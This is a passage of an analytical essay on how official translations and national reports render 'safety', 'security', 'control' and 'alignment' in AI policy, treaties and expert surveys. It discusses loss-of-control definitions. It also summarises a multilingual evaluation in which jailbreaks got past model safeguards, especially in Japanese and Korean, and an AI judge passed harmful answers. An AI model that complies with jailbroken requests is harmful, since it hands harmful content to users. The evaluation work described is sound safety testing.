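The difference in dates is harder to assess. The English survey took place a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, while ETRI published its comparison on 31 December 2024, after two international AI summits, one of them in Seoul. Practices that were new in 2023 were more familiar by then, and if this familiarity had any effect, it should have raised Korean support. But the letter may have made the foreign experts unusually willing to support restraint.

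Neither version defined alignment. Respondents who agreed that companies should use "alignment techniques" might have meant obedience to users, human values or compliance with the law. The close agreement on that statement (1.63 and 1.75) may hide the same differences found between the reports.

### Japan's survey of future technologies

Japan's NISTEP has surveyed experts roughly every five years since 1971 to find out which technologies the country should support. For the twelfth survey, according to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), panels of specialists drew up about 836 topics reaching as far as 2055. Experts rated each topic's importance and Japan's position in it, and estimated when it would become reality. NISTEP planned two Delphi rounds between June and September 2024, with the second open only to people who had answered the first. Ministries and funding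 agencies should be able to use the results when they set research goals, according to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024).

岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* ("Trends in science and technology forecasts on generative AI and artificial intelligence"), searched the Delphi surveys for topics that mention AI. They found none in the 2010 survey, 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the latest. Those 44 topics have importance scores ranging from the 60s to 86. Two topics share the highest score, one on creating jobs with AI while halving working hours and the other on using AI to compare designs for infrastructure. Two versions of a topic on preventing the spread of disinformation scored 85 and 79.

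A topic on measures to deal with a singularity scored 78, almost exactly the average for the AI topics. The topic on general-purpose AI better than human experts scored 79, and the one on AI that can explain its judgements scored 76. None of the short descriptions mentions alignment.

A score of 78 suggests that Japanese experts consider preparing for a singularity about as worthwhile as an ordinary AI project. It doesn't show that they expect one, since people can think an event is important to prepare for without thinking it likely. France's rapporteurs, by contrast, discussed the singularity alongside the film *Terminator*.

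AI safety, however, is far from the top of the survey as a whole. 小岩井 (2026), using a different index, reports that the five most important topics were recycling materials in battery production, managing urban floods, predicting breaches in river embankments, protecting the control systems of infrastructure and vehicles from intruders, and forecasting severe weather. The fourth concerns hacking rather than control of AI. Japan has frequent floods and few raw materials, so these priorities are understandable, and they are weak evidence of how dangerous the experts think AI is.

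### A better question

The Japanese and Korean results can't be combined, because one survey covers what the state should support and the other covers what companies should do. No one seems to have surveyed experts in several of these countries with the same questions about risk in the same months. Politico's poll did something similar for the general public in six Western countries, including France, Germany and Spain.

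Some suitable questions already exist. For *인공지능 확산에 따른 전문가 위험 인식조사* ("Survey of experts' perception of risk from the spread of AI"), the Korea Institute of Public Administration (2017) asked experts in June 2017 to rate the likelihood of six outcomes on a five-point scale: AI causing minor inconvenience, inducing people to follow its orders, killing people, causing mass slaughter, enslaving humanity and exterminating humanity. It also asked whether people can manage and control the risks of AI, and how important it would be to halt development temporarily if someone detected a danger.

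A scale like this avoids the main fault of ETRI's question about human survival, because experts can rate extinction as unlikely without having to rank it against climate change. Researchers could recruit equal numbers of developers, safety specialists and legal scholars in each country, so that a difference between professions would not be mistaken for a difference between nations. They would also have to specify whose intentions, which values or which laws any question about alignment refers to.

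## How official translations render safety, control and alignment

A document and its official translation differ in little except language, so comparing them is the best way to isolate the effect of language. The International AI Safety Report is the most useful example because the British government published French and Spanish summaries of both the interim edition of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025.

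The translators rendered the main definitions fairly well. Most of the problems come from ordinary words such as "safety", "monitoring" and "reliably". A translation may use one word for two concepts or several words for one, keep an English word without defining it, or change the meaning.

### Who does the translating

The United Nations has six official languages, including French and Spanish, and the European Union has 24, including German. Neither has to publish in Japanese or Korean. Spanish speakers therefore have an official version of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), while Koreans rely on their own AI Safety Institute.

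Korea AISI announced an official Korean version of the 2025 International AI Safety Report on 4 March 2026 (*2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*, 2026). By then the next English edition was already out. The institute's experts translated the report, emphasizing consistent terminology, and added some examples of Korean law and technology. A passage with no English counterpart may therefore be one of these additions rather than a translator's mistake.

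The UK government's French and Spanish translations of the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cover only the executive summaries. The glossary is still in English.

The quality of the translations also varies. The list of contributors to Bengio's *Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2025) renders the name of the American computer scientist Edward W. Felten as "Eduardo W. Fieltro" (*fieltro* is Spanish for "felt"). It also lists Gopal Ramchurn, who belongs to an organisation called Responsible AI UK, as the person responsible for AI in the United Kingdom. A human translator is unlikely to make these mistakes, so software probably translated at least part of the text and nobody checked it closely.

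The previous year's Spanish summary, the UK government's *Informe científico internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, seems to be the work of different translators. It calls general-purpose AI "IA de uso general", while the 2025 summary uses "IA de propósito general". It also has European spellings where the 2025 summary has Latin American words such as *computadoras*. The summaries show what Spanish-speaking officials can read, but odd wording in either one is weak evidence of what those officials think.

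### Two notions in one word

The table gives the usual words for safety and security in each language.

| Language | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| German | *Sicherheit* | *Sicherheit* |
| French | *sûreté* or *sécurité* | *sécurité*, but *sûreté* in aviation |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | *seguridad*, sometimes *protección* |
| Japanese | 安全 (*anzen*) or セーフティ (*sēfuti*) | セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*), or 安心 (*anshin*) in a set phrase |
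| Korean | 안전 (*anjeon*) | 보안 (*boan*) against attackers, 안보 (*anbo*) for a nation |

German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, so readers depend on context to tell which is meant. In the German text of the AI Act, the European Union (2024) promises a high level of protection for "Gesundheit, Sicherheit" (health, safety), and a document from the Council of the EU mentions risks to the "Gesundheit und Sicherheit von Personen" (health and safety of persons). Next to "health", the word clearly means protection from harm. On its own, *KI-Sicherheit* could refer to a programme against accidents or against hackers, though a writer can specify the second meaning with a compound such as *Cybersicherheit*.

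Spanish has the same problem with *seguridad*. Where the 2025 report discusses the safety and security implications of a new model, Bengio's Spanish summary has "seguridad y protección" (safety and protection). This keeps two separate terms, but the meaning of the second is unclear. Elsewhere in the summary, *protección* covers defence against malfunctions as well as malicious use, so a reader has no reason to connect it with attackers in particular.

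Because "seguridad" means both safety and security, Spanish translations can hide a change of policy. The report's Spanish translation calls Britain's AI Safety Institute, which provided part of the secretariat, the "Instituto de Seguridad de IA". The institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and it appears under that name in KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), about an event that the Korea Development Institute organised with it in Seoul. The natural Spanish translation of the new name is identical to the old one, so a Spanish reader could easily miss the change. A Korean translator would notice it at once, because translating the new name requires choosing between a word for protection from hackers and one for national security. Korea AISI avoids the choice by writing "영국 AISI" (UK AISI), which fits both names.

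"Control" causes more confusion than "safety", because Spanish *control*, like French *contrôle*, can also mean a check. Both 2025 summaries use the word this way for spot checks of a model's behaviour ("contrôles ponctuels", "controles puntuales"). The French summary of 2024, the UK government's *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l’IA avancée*, says that independent outsiders can in principle "contrôler les modèles" that a company has developed. The Spanish translators used the unambiguous *auditar*. Translating the French verb as "control" would wrongly suggest that outsiders can control the models rather than inspect them.

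In the 2025 Spanish summary, the translators used *control* or *controlar* in five places where the French has *surveillance* or *surveiller* (monitoring, to monitor). Some of these are harmless, since "controlling risks" is a normal phrase in both languages, but one changes the meaning. Bengio's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025) describes hardware mechanisms that might help customers and regulators to "mieux surveiller" (better monitor) AI systems in use, though these mechanisms do not yet exist in reliable form. The Spanish summary uses "controlar" here. A regulator who can monitor a system may still be unable to stop it, so a Spanish reader could expect a remedy for loss of control that nobody has proposed.

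A Spanish word that covers two English meanings doesn't always mislead. *Política* means both politics and policy, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has to distinguish the two. In the Spanish version, its mandate is "apolítico" (non-political), and it aims to keep its work relevant to "las políticas" (policies) without prescribing them. The plural removes the ambiguity. Translators who notice this kind of problem can usually find a similar solution, which suggests that the mistakes over *control* come more from haste than from the Spanish language.

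### One notion in several words

French has two words for safety, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, and official writers have not agreed on one. The title of the 2024 summary uses *sécurité*. The translators switched to *sûreté* in 2025, but the page header still has *sécurité*, probably because nobody updated it. The change let them translate "safety and security" as "sûreté et de sécurité", with a separate word for each. It also matches nuclear regulators' usage. But they did not apply it throughout, and safety-critical fields are still "critiques pour la sécurité".

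French civil aviation uses the two words in the opposite way to the 2025 translators, with *sûreté* for protection against hijackers and bombs and *sécurité* for the prevention of accidents. The French state hasn't adopted the translators' solution either. In the same month, it announced INESIA, which has *sécurité* in its name. EU law also uses *sécurité*. Where the German version of the Council document has *Sicherheit*, the French version has "la santé et la sécurité des personnes".

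The difference between *sûreté* and *sécurité* is mostly one of style. "Santé et sécurité" is a set phrase from workplace and product law, and no French company would think it referred to hackers. But a ministry that took *sûreté* from the 2025 summary and *sécurité* from the AI Act might conclude that they were two subjects and assign them to different departments.

Korean, by contrast, splits "security" into two words, 보안 and 안보. Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) announces a forecast with three scenarios, one of which combines geopolitical division with "안보 우선 AI 안전", AI safety that puts national security first. The phrase is clear in Korean and easy to put into English. A literal Spanish or German translation would use the same word for safety and security, so the translator would have to add "national". That is easy for someone who has seen the Korean but hard for someone working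 from another translation.

The Spanish translations are the least consistent in rendering "monitoring". The 2024 translation used *seguimiento*. The 2025 translation used *monitorización* in one sentence, *control* in others, and *supervisión* for employers monitoring their staff. A Spanish official who searched the 2025 text for *monitorización* would find only a small part of its material on monitoring. The French translators used *surveillance* in both years, which works well in French, though an English reader might think of spying.

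The 2025 Spanish summary also uses its own abbreviation, MLA, for large language models ("modelos lingüísticos amplios"), whereas the French text keeps the English LLM. Translating everything has a drawback too, because the usual abbreviation would have helped Spanish readers find other work on the subject.

### English words without a definition

Japan's AI Safety Institute took its name almost entirely from English. AISI Japan's introductory slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025), write both "safety" and "institute" as English words in Japanese script, although the slides also use the Japanese word for safety, 安全. The borrowed word is useful for a new institution because it links the institute to its foreign counterparts and doesn't suggest road or workplace safety. But it also carries over the ambiguity of the English "AI safety", so a Japanese reader can't tell from the name alone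 whether the institute deals with attackers.

アライメント (alignment) has the same drawback, since the word itself doesn't show whose wishes a system should follow.

Borrowing an English word is harmless if the writer explains it. In the 2024 French summary, the translators kept "scaling" in English but explained it as a continual increase in the resources that developers use to train models. A year later, "mise à l'échelle" replaced the English word with the same explanation, which helped readers more than the switch to French did.

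### Loss of control in four versions

The most serious translation differences are those that change the claim. All four summaries define loss of control, so their definitions are the best test for such changes.

| Summary | When society or people lose control | Why current AI doesn't pose the risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, French, 2024 | Society can't sufficiently restrain AI systems, even if "leur capacité de causer du tort" (their capacity to cause harm) is beyond doubt | It lacks the necessary "capacités" (capabilities) |
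| UK government, Spanish, 2024 | Society can't put a real brake on AI systems, even when they evidently "están provocando daños" (are causing harm) | "la concepción de los actuales sistemas" (the design of current systems) poses no such risk |
| Bengio, French, 2025 | Systems operate outside anyone's control, "sans moyen clair pour reprendre le contrôle" (with no clear means of regaining control) | It lacks the necessary "capacités" (capabilities) |
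| Bengio, Spanish, 2025 | Systems operate outside anyone's control, "sin un camino claro para recuperar el control" (with no clear path to regaining control) | It lacks the necessary "capacidades" (capabilities) |

The two 2025 definitions match closely, but the two from 2024 differ. In the Spanish version, the systems are already doing damage and society can't stop them. The French version requires only that everyone knows they could do such damage. The French definition is more useful to a government that wants early warning, because it can apply before anyone is harmed.

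The 2024 Spanish summary's reference to design is almost certainly a mistake, since the other three summaries all mention capabilities, and it changes the claim considerably. Because capabilities grow, a reader who learns that today's systems aren't capable enough to pose the risk will ask when they might be. If the summary instead says their design is harmless, the reader may conclude that the risk comes only from other kinds of systems and stop paying attention to current ones.

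The definition of loss of control differs more between the 2024 and 2025 editions than between any two languages. Under the 2024 definition, control is lost when *society* can no longer restrain a system, whereas the 2025 definition requires the system to be outside *everyone's* control. If a company runs a dangerous system that obeys it perfectly, and no government is strong enough to make the company stop, that is a loss of control only under the 2024 definition.

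The 2025 translations also differ in a passage where the experts argue against fatalism. Uncertainty can make AI seem like something that just happens to people, they argue, when in fact societies and governments will decide its future. The French uses "quelque chose que nous subissons" (something we passively undergo), while in the Spanish, uncertainty can make AI feel "fuera de nuestro control" (out of our control). This passage isn't about loss of control, but a few pages later the same summary treats AI outside human control as a possible future on which experts are divided. A Spanish reader could therefore be unsure whether the experts consider loss of control a risk or just a feeling.

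### Alignment without the word

None of the four summaries uses a word for alignment, but the idea appears twice in plain language. The 2024 summaries list the difficulty of getting AI systems to behave as they are supposed to among the factors that increase many risks at once. The UK government's French summary uses "comme il se doit" (as is proper), and its Spanish summary uses "según lo previsto" (as planned).

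The Spanish wording is about what the developers or users intended, while the French suggests some standard of conduct, though perhaps only faintly, since *comme il se doit* is a common phrase that people use without much thought. The casino system that tempts struggling gamblers behaves exactly as planned, but few people would say it behaves as is proper.

The idea also appears in a list of questions on which, in 2025, researchers widely agreed that progress would be useful. The last asks how to design general-purpose AI that behaves "de manière fiable" (reliably) in French, or "de manera segura" (safely) in Spanish. The Spanish translators used *manera confiable* for *fiable* in two questions on the same list, so they could have used it here. A system can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable. A program that finds weaknesses in hospital computers every time someone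 asks is reliable, while one that refuses every request is fairly safe but useless. If the Spanish government funded research based on this list, it could fund something different from what the French list describes.

### Safety and peace of mind in Japan

Japan's official phrase for good AI is "安全・安心で信頼できるAI", usually translated as "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". 安全 means safety and 信頼できる means trustworthy, but 安心 (*anshin*), translated here as "secure", means peace of mind. AISI Japan uses the phrase to describe the aim of a voluntary group of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, an international effort Japan began in 2023.

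The difference is visible in the institute's English slides. AISI Japan (2025) presents a government strategy under the heading "Ensuring AI safety and security", which seems to translate the same pair of words. The examples under it are governance, safety considerations, measures against false information, and intellectual property. They make sense as ways to reassure the public, but none is specifically about protection from attackers, which an English-speaking official would expect from "security". How safe people feel with a chatbot may not match how well it is defended against hackers.

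Official translations can also change titles. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ年次レポート2025* is literally an "AI safety annual report", but its English title is "National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025". The Japanese title fits better, since the announcement says in both languages that the report covers the institute's activities during the year. A foreign reader who relies on the English title might expect a survey of the whole country and mistake a gap in the institute's work for a gap in Japan's.

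### Claims and duties

One way to tell differences of substance from differences of style is to ask whether someone could prove, or comply with, one version but not the other. The table applies this test to some smaller differences between the French and Spanish summaries.

| Subject | French | Spanish | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who thinks current AI can't escape control (2024) | "L'opinion générale" (general opinion) | "amplio consenso" (broad consensus) | Alters the claim, because the French could mean the public |
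| Annual improvement in algorithms (2024) | "par 1,5" (by 1.5) | "entre 1,5 y 3 veces" (between 1.5 and 3 times) | Alters the claim |
| The sceptics' view of loss of control (2025) | "peu plausible" (not very plausible) | "inverosímil" (implausible) | Alters the claim slightly |
| The middle view of its probability (2025) | "modeste" (modest) | "moderada" (moderate) | Alters the claim slightly |
| Malicious use (2025) | *utilisation malveillante* | *uso malicioso* or *uso malintencionado* | Style |
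| Malfunctions (2025) | *dysfonctionnements* | *mal funcionamiento* or *fallos* | Style |

Annual improvements in algorithms compound. After five years, an annual improvement of 1.5 times makes algorithms about 8 times as efficient (1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6), while one of 3 times makes them 243 times as efficient (3⁵). French readers have only the lower figure, with no sign of how wide the range is.

Another number went wrong in 2025. In the Spanish summary, if trends continue, developers will use 10,000 times as much computing power to train some models in 2030 as they used for the largest models of 2023. In French it is the *cost* of training that will be 10,000 times higher. Suppose the most expensive model of 2023 cost $100 million to train. The French forecast would then imply

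$100 million × 10,000 = $1 trillion

for a single model. The Spanish version implies much less, because the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall. A French official could reasonably dismiss the forecast as absurd, and with it the warning that AI may keep improving quickly.

These differences change what the summaries claim, but they can't alter anyone's duties because the summaries recommend no policies. Differences between versions of a law can. In EU law, all language versions are equally authentic, so the French text, the European Union's *Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), isn't legally a translation of the English one. If two versions differ, the EU's Court of Justice compares them and considers the purpose of the rule. A mistake in one language therefore doesn't automatically bind the people who read that language, though a company may not find out about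 the mistake until it is in court.

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, on the systemic risks of general-purpose models, is the passage in the AI Act closest to the vocabulary of AI safety. The risks it describes include problems of control connected with alignment with human intent. A recital explains the reasons for a law and helps courts interpret it, but imposes no duty by itself. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is in the Act's articles, so a loose translation of "alignment" in the recital would do less damage than a loose translation of "assess" or "reduce" in the articles. Still, "intent" refers to what people want a system to do, and a translation that suggested values instead could lead companies to look for a different kind of failure.

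The confusion between monitoring and control could create different legal duties if the wording of these reports were carried into law. The 2025 summaries discuss models whose parameters anyone can download. According to the French summary, it is difficult or impossible for the developer of such a model to "surveiller ou [...] atténuer" (monitor or mitigate) harmful uses, where the Spanish summary has "controlar". Suppose legislators required developers to *surveiller* harmful uses, with *controlar* in the Spanish text. A developer that searched for reports of misuse and passed them to the authorities would have a good case that it complied with the French rule, but the Spanish rule might require it to be able to stop the misuse. As both summaries explain, nobody can recall all the copies of a model once people have downloaded it, so the Spanish rule, read this way, would in effect ban such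 models.

### Which reports exist in English

At least some of the reports discussed so far have an English version, but often only in part.

| Report | English version |
|---|---|
| *HispanIA 2040*, Spain's foresight study | A web page |
| The German parliament's study of deepfakes | A summary on TAB's website |
| Japan's 2016 principles for AI research | A handout for G7 ministers |
| Japan's 2018 principles for using AI | A draft |
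| The annual report of AISI Japan | An English edition |
| The ITAS review of 81 papers on existential risk | The original is in English |

A partial translation can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. The English web page for *HispanIA 2040* is much more cautious about human-level AI than the Spanish introduction, so a British official who read only the page would think the Spanish government's advisers more open-minded than they are. The translators did nothing wrong, and finding the difference requires reading the Spanish text rather than comparing individual words.

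## What the differences mean for international coordination

Differences in language and emphasis hinder coordination only where they cause a failure that clearer wording would have prevented. That could happen in four ways. Governments may prioritize different dangers. A treaty may impose different obligations in different official languages. Incident reports and risk thresholds from different countries may not match. Officials who rely on English summaries may never learn of work in other languages.

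The evidence suggests that differences in wording seldom keep governments from reaching an agreement. They cause more problems afterwards, when somebody has to interpret a rule or test a model.

### Which danger comes first

*Protéger la démocratie contre les perturbations causées par l'intelligence artificielle* (Bergamini, 2026) shows how hard it is to infer a position from a ranking. It is a draft resolution by the Italian politician Deborah Bergamini for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It starts with the abuse of personal data, then covers biased systems, deepfakes, foreign interference and the targeting of voters. It mentions loss of control in one sentence, in the thirteenth paragraph, about a "super IA" that might become conscious and escape all human control.

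These politicians may be more willing to help on loss of control than the order of the paragraphs suggests. Bergamini asks states to consider red lines and "un moratoire sur le développement de la super IA" (a moratorium on developing super AI), one of the most drastic policies anyone has proposed. The committee adopted the draft unanimously.

Different rankings can still slow negotiations, because an agenda has limited room. Mostly, though, they reflect what each body exists to do, so an assembly concerned with democracy will naturally start with elections. Language adds a smaller problem, because one word can cover different aims. Bergamini worries that AI will escape *contrôle humain*, and two paragraphs later calls for *contrôle démocratique* over AI systems. Governments could endorse "control" together and then fund different work, with one country paying engineers and another paying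 regulators.

### One treaty in several languages

Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives equal authority to every language version of a treaty that the parties have authenticated, meaning formally confirmed as a text of the treaty, unless they agree that one version prevails. A translation that a ministry makes for its own use has no such status.

Interpreters presume that a treaty's terms have the same meaning in every authentic text. If they find a difference in meaning, they first apply the usual rules of interpretation, which cover ordinary meaning, context, purpose and, if necessary, the drafting history. If the difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in view of the treaty's purpose.

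In the LaGrand case, the International Court of Justice had to reconcile the French and English texts of its own statute. In March 1999 it ordered the United States to do all it could to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national in Arizona, while the court considered Germany's complaint. Arizona executed him anyway. Whether the order was binding depended on the statute, which refers in French to measures that "doivent être prises" (must be taken) and in English to measures that "ought to be taken". The court resolved the difference by considering the purpose of its power to order such measures. In 2001, two years after the execution, it found that these orders are binding, since otherwise a state could make the final judgment pointless.

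A treaty on AI could raise the same problem, perhaps with no court to settle it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which had not entered into force by June 2026, is authentic in English and French. A treaty under the UN's conventional weapons convention would normally be authentic in the six UN languages. Neither treaty would have an authentic text in German, Japanese or Korean, so nobody could cite the Japanese version against the English one. But most Japanese companies would read the ministry's translation, and a mistake in it could lead them to break the rules unknowingly.

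### Incidents, thresholds and unread reports

Suppose two countries exchange reports of loss of control. Each has 100 incidents a year in which operators struggle to stop a system, and in 99 of them they succeed within a day. One country uses the Japanese panel's 2016 definition, under which control counts as lost once it becomes difficult, and reports all 100. The other uses the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report and reports one at most. The totals would make the first country look about a hundred times as dangerous.

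Even in a perfect English translation, both countries' reports would use the term "loss of control" for what may be different events. The countries would need to agree on a definition or, better, share the underlying facts, such as how long each system ran and what it took to stop it. A common risk threshold is similarly of little use unless every country measures the same thing.

Work missing from English is harder to notice, and the cautious English page about *HispanIA 2040* is the clearest example. Ideas seem to pass more easily from English into other languages than the reverse. SPRi's Korean classification of risks combines English-language lists, and Bergamini quotes the International AI Safety Report in French. Someone negotiating limits on very powerful models would want to know that the Korean experts in ETRI's survey liked that kind of limit least. An English-speaking official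 who notices the borrowing from English may conclude that reports in other languages contain nothing new, and so miss findings like this.

### The case that language hardly matters

Negotiators might think these worries have little practical importance. Specialists from Seoul, Paris and Madrid already work together in English. They often know the terms from the same papers, and they can ask one another what they mean. Confusion also arises within English, which has competing definitions of loss of control.

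Countries' positions do not follow language either. When governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia both opposed negotiating a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for one. These seven countries use German, Dutch, French, Portuguese, Spanish and English, and Ireland and New Zealand disagreed with the United States despite sharing its language.

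*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the reluctant countries are also the ones that have the technology. A state that expects to gain from a weapon has a reason to resist limits on it, even if it understands those limits well.

Vague words can also be useful. Every government can sign a declaration in favour of "safe" AI and meet again the following year. If they first had to agree on whether the word covers hackers, machines that don't follow instructions or unemployment, some would leave and lose contacts that might help them in a crisis. On this view, negotiators knowingly accept an ambiguous word to reach an agreement, and a strict glossary would take that option away.

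This is persuasive about how governments reach agreements. It is less persuasive about what happens when they try to carry them out.

### Two models in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has dropped the word "safety" from its English name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In late 2024 the network's American, British and Singaporean members ran the same three tests on one model, including one test that covered fourteen languages. The network said that the aim was to learn how to test together rather than to produce new results, and that the technical experts met every week.

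*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise led by Singapore. It covered ten languages, including French, Japanese and Korean but not German or Spanish. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. They tested the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and human reviewers checked the ratings.

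On average, the reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, though English results were worse on privacy. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese and Korean, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

The exercise also shows why a shared threshold is harder than it looks. The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, compared with 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. Suppose that several countries agreed to allow only models with at least 80% acceptable answers, and the AI judge gave a model exactly 80% in Japanese. With that rate of disagreement, the human figure could be anywhere between

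80 − 18.9 = 61.1% and 80 + 18.9 = 98.9%

It would probably be below 80%, because disagreements most often came from answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The AI judge often let these pass.

Some mismatches came from differences between countries' laws. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, and one copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for misuse there.

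Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. Korea AISI also lists imperfect translation and subjective scoring among the findings. Adapted prompts would be more realistic but less alike across countries, so a gap between two countries' scores might come from the prompts instead of the model.

The officials cooperated well enough, much as the sceptics would predict. The problem was with the models, because one that refuses a request in English may comply in Korean, and an institute that tests only in English would miss this. It is uncertain how far this applies to catastrophic risk, because none of the five categories covered loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. The results also come from just two models and a single run in each language.

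### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has given scientists and governments separate forums. *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la Humanidad* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, proposed an independent scientific panel, partly modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and identify where scientists agree. Governments would compare their rules in a policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, with 40 experts on the panel, and scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026.

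The panel could reduce some of the differences in how governments rank the dangers. A Spanish minister whose advisers place human-level AI in the next century and a French senator whose office thinks it possible much sooner could consult the same evidence in their own languages. But the panel can't tell governments which danger to spend money on first, because that depends on their values and circumstances, and its mandate keeps it from prescribing policy.

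The UN's advisers also found that many countries took no part in international AI initiatives, a much larger obstacle than language and one that better translation would not remove. They looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries, including France, Germany and Japan, had taken part in all of them. 118 countries had taken part in none, including 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

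### "Human control" in six languages

The Geneva talks belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026 the parties gave a group of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The parties understood their disagreement, which came from differing interests.

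They had got this far partly by avoiding precise language. The experts' 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists later changes to the draft, including the removal of a definition of "lethal".

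In September 2026 the experts agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. The Chair said the meaning was the same and that the new wording avoided terms delegations might understand differently. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. A missile battery can fire without data from a weather station, so the two aren't functionally integrated. Under the looser wording, Sari argues, a sensor or computer might count as part of a weapon just because it could contribute to targeting, and states might then have to review its legality. The compromise made agreement easier but postponed deciding which components count as part of a weapon.

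"Control" has a similar history. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and noted that others had taken it up in different ways. By December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling Text* (2025) instead required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments can accept this wording more easily because they can argue that some contexts call for very little control. The organisers of a side event in the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, called the change a retreat from "meaningful".

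A treaty would need the phrase "human control" in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Russian *kontrol'* can mean a check, like its French and Spanish counterparts, and Russian has another word, *upravlenie*, for operating or steering a machine. An officer who glances at a list of targets before an attack has arguably exercised *contrôle humain*, but few English speakers would say that the officer controlled the weapon. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would require anyone interpreting the treaty to reconcile the different language versions in view of its purpose, but states that had left the purpose vague would probably disagree about that too.

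Specific requirements would probably help more than a search for a perfect equivalent of "control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control also contains specific measures. Another paragraph requires the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. If the final text spells out what a commander must know and be able to do, a loose translation of "control" will do much less harm.

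### How the nuclear agency separated safety from security

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on the terms "safety" and "security" for decades. The *Glossaire de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires de l’AIEA* (2022) describes how the agency's programmes on nuclear installations, radiation, waste and transport each developed their own safety terms. Security guidance began separately in 1975, with advice to states on the physical protection of nuclear material. In 1996 the agency created a nuclear safety department and a common procedure for writing standards, and the need for consistent terms became obvious. The IAEA published its first safety glossary in 2007 and added the security terms in the 2022 edition.

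Spanish has only *seguridad*, so the agency's translators add an adjective. In the IAEA's *Glosario de seguridad nuclear tecnológica y física del OIEA* (2022), they explain the rule in a preface:

| English | Spanish | French | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | *seguridad (tecnológica)* | *sûreté* | Proper operation, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences |
| Nuclear security | *seguridad física* | *sécurité* | Preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts |

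French already had two words, but the agency had to settle which meant safety and which meant security. Its 1989 safety codes have *sûreté* in their titles, yet they appeared in a series called "collection Sécurité". Outside the nuclear industry, in aviation and elsewhere, the meanings can still be reversed. The *Glossary* from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur defines *sûreté* as protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, with an explicit exception for nuclear safety. The words are not self-explanatory, and the agency's choice works because people in the industry have learned it.

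The Spanish terms have spread beyond the agency. ONKI, a Finnish service that hosts the EU's multilingual vocabulary, shows the same pair with a warning not to confuse them. But the rule has never worked everywhere, partly because "safety" in English sometimes covers both ideas. The agency used *seguridad tecnológica* in the title of its 2007 glossary, plain *seguridad* in 2018 and both adjectives in 2022. Because of the ambiguity in English, the translators of the 2022 glossary mostly used *seguridad* without an adjective and left readers to infer the meaning from context.

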